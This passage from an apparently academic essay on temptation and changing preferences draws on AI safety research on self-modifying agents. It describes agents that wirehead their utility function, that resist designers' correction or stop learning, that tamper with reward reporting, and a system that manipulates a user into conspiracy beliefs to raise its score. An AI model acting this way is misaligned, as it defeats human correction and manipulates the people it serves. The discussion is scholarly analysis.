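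The rule doesn't solve the original coffee-break case. After the first episode, the viewer ranks two episodes highest, so the ranking isn't circular. Andreou's rule is to choose the highest-ranked option whenever there is one, so by that ranking the viewer should keep watching. The viewer might still consider two episodes "poor" and one "great" while preferring two. But Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, argues that someone who prefers an option they consider merely okay to one they consider great has made a mistake. The mistake could be in the categories or in the preference. If the viewer's categories change along with the preference, we again have no fixed standard.

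Thoma also doubts that we need categories for the self-torturer. We could instead rule out an option A whenever some option B is preferred both to A and to everything A is preferred to. A setting with little pain and plenty of money would rule out the agonising settings. The rule uses only preferences, but it applies them to the whole series of choices, so it sometimes requires an agent to turn down the option they prefer in a particular choice, such as the next increase in voltage.

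### Giving up momentary preference as the standard

Thoma thinks the arguments of Gauthier and McClennen leave us with two options. We can keep present preferences as the standard of instrumental rationality and accept that resisting temptation is irrational, at least until someone finds a better argument. Or we can deny that present preferences are the standard.

If we keep the standard, an impulse sets the viewer's goal for as long as it puts a second episode at the top of their ranking. During that time, the viewer has no more reason to follow their earlier plan than to follow a stranger's advice. An impulse that doesn't change the ranking sets no goal, however strong it feels.

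Thoma prefers the second option, which treats a preference as a fallible summary of what the person cares about. People usually start deliberating with attitudes to particular features of their options, such as finishing the work or seeing how the story ends, and only then form an overall preference. They can make mistakes in this process. Someone might even prefer an option that they think is worse in one respect and better in none. Thoma argues that it would be odd to say rationality requires them to choose it.

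On this account, whether it is rational for the viewer to stop depends on whether their underlying desires change during the break. If those desires favour watching only one episode throughout, the ranking the viewer forms when tempted misrepresents them, and stopping is rational in the ordinary way. No theory of resolutions is then needed to justify stopping, though the viewer may still need a resolution in order to stop. If the desires change, giving in may be rational. Rationality may even require giving in in the epidural case, where the later preference may be the more accurate one.

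Both rankings may also be consistent with the underlying desires. A viewer who cares about both the story and the work may have no settled view of how to weigh them. Thoma thinks an argument like Gauthier's could succeed in this case. Sticking to either ranking would be reasonable, but switching between them could leave the viewer with no television at all, which is worse by both rankings than watching one episode.

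If preferences are only summaries, an impulse doesn't become a goal just because it ranks first for forty minutes. It still deserves some weight if it reflects something the viewer cares about. Pettigrew describes a proposal by Andreou that a well-functioning agent gives each of its competing desires a turn, and sometimes acts on one out of turn when there is an especially good chance to satisfy it. Such an agent will sometimes give in to temptation even though it is functioning well.

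It can be hard to tell which of these descriptions fits a particular viewer. Thoma suggests that because the reversal is temporary, we could take it as evidence that the viewer wanted to stop all along and was briefly confused. That is plausible for someone who gives in once or twice. But a viewer who has wanted a second episode after every first one for ten years also has a stable desire, even though they feel it for less than an hour a day.

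## Whether an agent that follows its impulses keeps the same goal

A viewer who has wanted a second episode every afternoon for ten years is at least predictable, but another person might do whatever they feel like at every hour of the day. We could say that this person has had one goal all along, to satisfy whatever impulse they have. We could also say that they get a new goal with each new impulse, or that they have no goals and only react to what is in front of them.

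We can't tell from what the person has done so far which description is right. But the descriptions lead to different predictions once the person can change what they will feel like doing later. Suppose it is Monday night, the last episode of a series comes out on Tuesday, and the person badly wants to find out how it ends. Someone offers them a harmless pill that would make them wake up with no interest in the series and an equally strong desire to lie on the sofa. The stream often fails and the sofa is always free, so they would be more likely to get what they want on Tuesday if they took the pill.

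A "satisfier", whose lasting goal is to satisfy their impulses, should take the pill, because tomorrow's impulse will then be easier to satisfy. A "serial agent", whose goals change with their impulses, should refuse it, because tonight's goal is to find out how the series ends and the pill would prevent that. A person with no goals has no reason to take or refuse it. They might swallow the pill because it is within reach, but they wouldn't cross the room to get it or to avoid it.

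The test works only for impulses about what happens after the choice. A serial agent who just wants to scratch an itch has no reason to care about tomorrow's impulses, and so would be as indifferent to the pill as someone with no goals.

### Why rational agents protect their goals

The serial agent's reason for refusing the pill is well known in discussions of artificial intelligence. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argues that almost all systems that can improve themselves will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants it to burn them. If the agent took on the arsonist's goal, it would spend its future working against everything it now cares about. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists even the milder change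 of being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might gain by adopting a taste for revenge and letting others see it, since this would make them less likely to attack. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to start liking a company's products, if the money would help it achieve its other goals. In both cases the agent changes its goals because doing so helps it achieve its present ones, so a change of goals doesn't prove that the agent was careless about them.

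Omohundro imagines another exception, closer to the satisfier, in which an agent's utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. This agent does best by altering the stored function. Most goals are different because they concern the world outside the agent. A chess robot that wants to win games gains nothing by changing the number in its memory that counts its wins, whereas one that wants that number to be as large as possible can change it without playing.

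A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* doubts that an agent could aim at its own utility function. A machine built to make paperclips wants paperclips. If it instead wanted "my utility function", the commenter argues, its goal would be "recursive and empty". This is true of an agent with no other wants, but a satisfier also has ordinary impulses, such as to eat or to find out how a story ends, and these give the goal its content. Similarly, a waiter who wants to bring the guests whatever they order has a definite goal as long as somebody orders something.

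### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and proved that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, an agent in their model chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function without penalty. Every function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies that score by a discount factor γ below 1 once for each step of delay.

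The "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the function it will have adopted by then. If *u*₁ is its present function, *u*₂ the one it picks now for the next step, and so on, it maximises the expected value of:

*u*₂(step 1) + γ*u*₃(step 2) + γ²*u*₄(step 3) + …

The other two agents score everything with the function they have now:

*u*₁(step 1) + γ*u*₁(step 2) + γ²*u*₁(step 3) + …

The "ignorant" agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself. The "realistic" agent foresees that a new utility function will lead it to choose differently.

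Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent, if it leaves its function alone, scores an average of 0.6 at each step. After the rewrite it no longer cares which moves it makes, and by the original function it would score only 0.1. These scores are illustrative. A score of 1 at every step adds up to:

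1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Counting from the first step after the decision, the agents value their options as follows:

| | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Their Theorem 14 states that rewriting its utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal for the hedonistic agent. No function can score a step above 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the rewrite reaches that maximum. Afterwards the agent might do anything, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving the maximum score.

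Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent, which values two plans equally if they involve the same ordinary actions but different rewrites. It predicts the same future for both plans and scores that future with the same function. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

By Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally by its original utility function will go on doing so, even though it could rewrite itself at any time. In the proof, an agent that chooses optimally at one step also chooses how it will choose at the next. If a new way of choosing would do worse in even one situation that might arise, adopting it would lower the expected score, and the agent foresees this. So it adopts only a way of choosing that does equally well, and the same reasoning applies at the following step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

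Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal way of choosing leaves the agent unmodified. That is also true of ignorant agents, so it offers little protection. Theorem 16 covers every optimal way of choosing, including those that break ties at random.

Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on more than intelligence. To keep its goal, an agent has to foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goal. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function. If the chess agent's original function adds up the rewards that the program reports, even a realistic agent might tamper with the program to make it report wins.

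### From rewriting to impulses

The hedonistic agent resembles the satisfier, and the realistic agent resembles the serial agent on Monday night. Applying the model to impulses is an interpretation. Everitt and colleagues' agent picks its next utility function, whereas people mostly find that their impulses have changed. People can still have some influence over their impulses by keeping biscuits out of the house, taking a drug that reduces appetite or not starting a series they know will absorb them.

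The satisfier's attitude doesn't depend on being able to make every outcome perfect without any sacrifice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a related result for an AI system that scores each moment by what a person wants at that moment. In the simplest version, the person has one set of preferences and the system can permanently replace it with another. If the new preferences allow a higher average score than the old ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will replace them, even if doing so greatly lowers its score along the way. A satisfier with a long enough future should likewise accept a lot of frustration to become easier to please.

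The ignorant agent has a goal and would object to being changed if it understood what was happening. Because it doesn't, it behaves like an agent with no goals, which doesn't mind being changed either. We could tell the two apart by explaining what the pill does. Someone who wanted to see the last episode and hadn't realised that the pill would stop them would then put it down. The blue-shooting robot would carry on as before, just as it did when someone fitted it with a lens that inverted colours. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, might still refuse a pill that removed his craving before tonight's dose, so he could be a serial agent.

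Theorem 16 also implies that a serial agent with full control over its future impulses would keep its first impulse forever, provided that impulse concerned the future, and so would have one lasting goal. Someone can keep acquiring new goals from moment to moment only if they can't control their impulses, don't foresee them, or want things that are over almost as soon as they start. Most people's impulses meet at least one of these conditions.

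### Goals that shift by themselves

An agent's preferences can also change on a schedule, without anyone rewriting them. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) describe an agent that divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days it has to wait. On Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
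|---|---|---|
| Value on Monday | 16 / 2 = 8 | 30 / 3 = 10 |
| Value on Tuesday | 16 / 1 = 16 | 30 / 2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent hopes to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it will take the 16. It uses the same rule for valuing payments on both days, and that rule produces the reversal. Since the agent judges Tuesday's choice by Monday's values, it has a reason to change the rule. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could increase the divisor by the number of days since the change. On Tuesday the two payments would then still be worth 8 and 10, so the agent would wait.

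This agent wants to alter its utility function for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot wants to keep its own. Both want their future choices to serve their present aims. Miller and Yampolskiy add that the agent might leave the function alone if it could bind its later self more easily, for example by withholding information. It might also dislike altering itself, or be unable to.

People who lock their savings away do something similar, but they are usually protecting a plan they have had for some time. Better evidence for the serial description would be someone protecting an impulse against a plan. A tempted viewer might switch off the alarm they set to end the coffee break because they know it would make them want to stop watching. While the impulse lasts, this viewer treats watching as a goal and acts to protect it. There is less reason to think this of a viewer who keeps watching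 but leaves the alarm on.

### When keeping a goal goes wrong

Protecting a goal is a good idea only if the goal is worth keeping. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. A similar problem arises when the function is meant to change as the agent learns more about what is valuable. A realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because its later versions would pursue the wrong things as judged by its present function.

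The protection is also fragile. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may fall short of the best option by a small amount ε. After *t* steps in which the agent could have modified itself, the future value it has lost by its original function can be as large as:

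ε / γ^(*t* − 1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

The loss can grow because of discounting. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1 that comes 22 steps from now counts for only about 0.1 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 may accept a rewrite today that leads to a loss of 1 by then. By step 45 the possible loss has reached 10, which is everything the agent could have gained from that point on.

Other mistakes don't build up like this. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.1 at each step, it loses at most 2 units of utility, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues obtained similar results for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor. Such agents still protect the nearly correct goal they have.

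These are worst cases, and a typical careless agent might lose much less. But they show how an agent could give up a lasting goal without facing any large temptation. Someone who cares a little less about each later month can give up next year's aims for a convenience today, and judged by what they care about today, the mistake is small.

### A drug that creates a desire and satisfies it

If people were satisfiers, they would welcome strong desires that were certain to be satisfied. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such an offer in "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterwards, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have a supply, so you can satisfy the desire at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or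 painful, though the desire would become very painful if left unsatisfied for an hour. The rest of your life goes on as before.

Parfit uses the case to argue against "Summative" theories of what is good for a person, which add up satisfied desires according to their strength and subtract the unsatisfied ones. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your regret at being an addict has a strength of 2 each day, these theories imply that every day of addiction makes you better off by 8. Parfit finds this implausible and expects most people would refuse the drug.

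Parfit was writing about people's interests, but the case also tests the satisfier description. A satisfier who wants as much satisfaction as possible should accept the drug, and should prefer a stronger version if there is one. If Parfit is right about how people would react, most people don't have this goal, including many who spend most of their time doing what they feel like.

A more modest satisfier might want only to leave no impulse unsatisfied. This person would gain nothing by satisfying a new impulse, so they would have no reason to want the drug, and the risk of running out would be a reason to refuse it. Parfit's case doesn't rule out this version. The pill on Monday night tests it better, because it replaces a desire that might be frustrated with one that won't be. Many people who live by their impulses would probably still refuse to lose interest in a story just before the end.

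Parfit shows that a desire can count even when you would rather not have it, so that preference alone doesn't rule out the morning desires. Someone in great pain has an intense desire for it to stop, and would much rather not have that desire, since without it they wouldn't be in pain. If such desires didn't count, the pain would not be bad for them. This is a problem for a version of the endorsement view that asks only which desires people would like to have. A defender can ask instead whether the person, while in pain, approves of acting on the desire to end it, as almost anyone would.

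Parfit prefers "Global" theories, which consider only a person's preferences about their life as a whole or some substantial part of it. You would prefer not to become an addict, and that preference already takes into account the desire for the drug you would feel each morning, so the desire doesn't count again. This gives the right answer in the drug case, but it is less helpful for someone who has never formed a preference about any substantial part of their life.

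Some changes of desire seem welcome. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, discusses a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't grow, so he would be better off wanting the height he has. A change of desire seems harder to welcome in the case of Faith, an example Yu takes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and needs to pass only one more set of tests. She could instead take a pill that would replace this ambition with an equally strong desire to be an Air Force pilot. Either way she would get what she wanted, yet it seems she should take the tests.

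Dorsey explains this by saying that Faith's reasons of self-interest come only from what she wants now. Yu objects that the man who wants to be taller would then have no self-interested reason to change his desire. Yu thinks the pill would frustrate other desires that Faith probably has but the story leaves out, such as keeping the ambitions central to who she is and not having her mind altered artificially.

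Yu's answer is believable for Faith, who has trained for years. But it makes her reason to refuse the pill depend on her caring about which desires she has. Someone who cared only about this morning's impulse might have no such hidden desires, and then their only reason to refuse would be that the pill would get in the way of that impulse.

### Judging by past, present or future preferences

Someone whose preferences will change has to decide which preferences to judge the change by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways for an AI system to decide this on a person's behalf, and finds faults in all of them. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but once he believes them, he rates each further showing at +100.

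If the system goes by what Bob wants at each moment, it will convert him whenever it expects at least three showings, because the later scores more than make up for the first. If it goes by what he wants at the end, one showing is enough, since the converted Bob approves of everything that happened. Going by his initial preferences protects him only if he doesn't start out as a believer. If he does, the system will keep him a believer and convert him again if he begins to have doubts.

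Serving a person's initial preferences can also go against the preferences they develop later. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new preferences. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

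Final preferences are unreliable even without manipulation. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would be glad of whichever he chose. If we judged each choice by how he felt afterwards, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. That removes the contradiction, but it favours whatever produces the strongest approval, which someone could exploit, as Bob's case shows.

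In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the same problem for people who decide for themselves. In one example, Anne and her partner have always dreamed of having a family, but for now she would rather keep travelling. She expects that if she had a baby, she would prefer to settle down.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs holds that Anne should go by her present preferences, since decision theory tells agents to maximise their current utilities. A serial agent decides this way, but it doesn't have to disregard its future self's desires. Anne may now care whether her later self gets what she wants. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion uses the same reasoning to explain why someone who learns that they will be rewired tonight to want to commit murder should warn others instead of buying knives. They care now about their future desires, but they care more about the victims.

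Strohmaier and Messerli think this doesn't deal with every conflict. Luke, who values hard work, might resent that he will one day prefer to go fishing, and so save less now to make sure he can't afford to retire. He has taken his later self into account and decided to thwart him. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed that people in Anne's position should ask which preferences they would prefer to have, but having a baby might change Anne's answer to that question too.

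Pettigrew's proposal is to take an average of what Anne's past, present and future selves want, giving more weight to some than to others. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate it with these figures:

| | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should therefore keep travelling. But suppose she has a second possible future self, who would value settling down at 5. If the two future selves share the weight of 0.3 equally, the value of settling down rises to 1.85 while that of travelling stays at 1.6, so she should have the child.

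The result depends heavily on the weights, and decision theory doesn't supply them. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one through shared memories, beliefs and especially values. A student who despises money, for instance, would feel alienated if they studied business only because they expected to care about money later. Pettigrew also thinks people owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Strohmaier and Messerli worry that this brings moral considerations into a theory of how to pursue one's own ends.

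Pettigrew's weights might make little difference for someone who lives entirely by impulse. Such a person's past, present and future selves share memories, but they may have few values in common and have made few sacrifices for one another. The less connected the selves are, the more weight the present one gets, and the closer acting on the weighted average comes to doing whatever the person feels like now.
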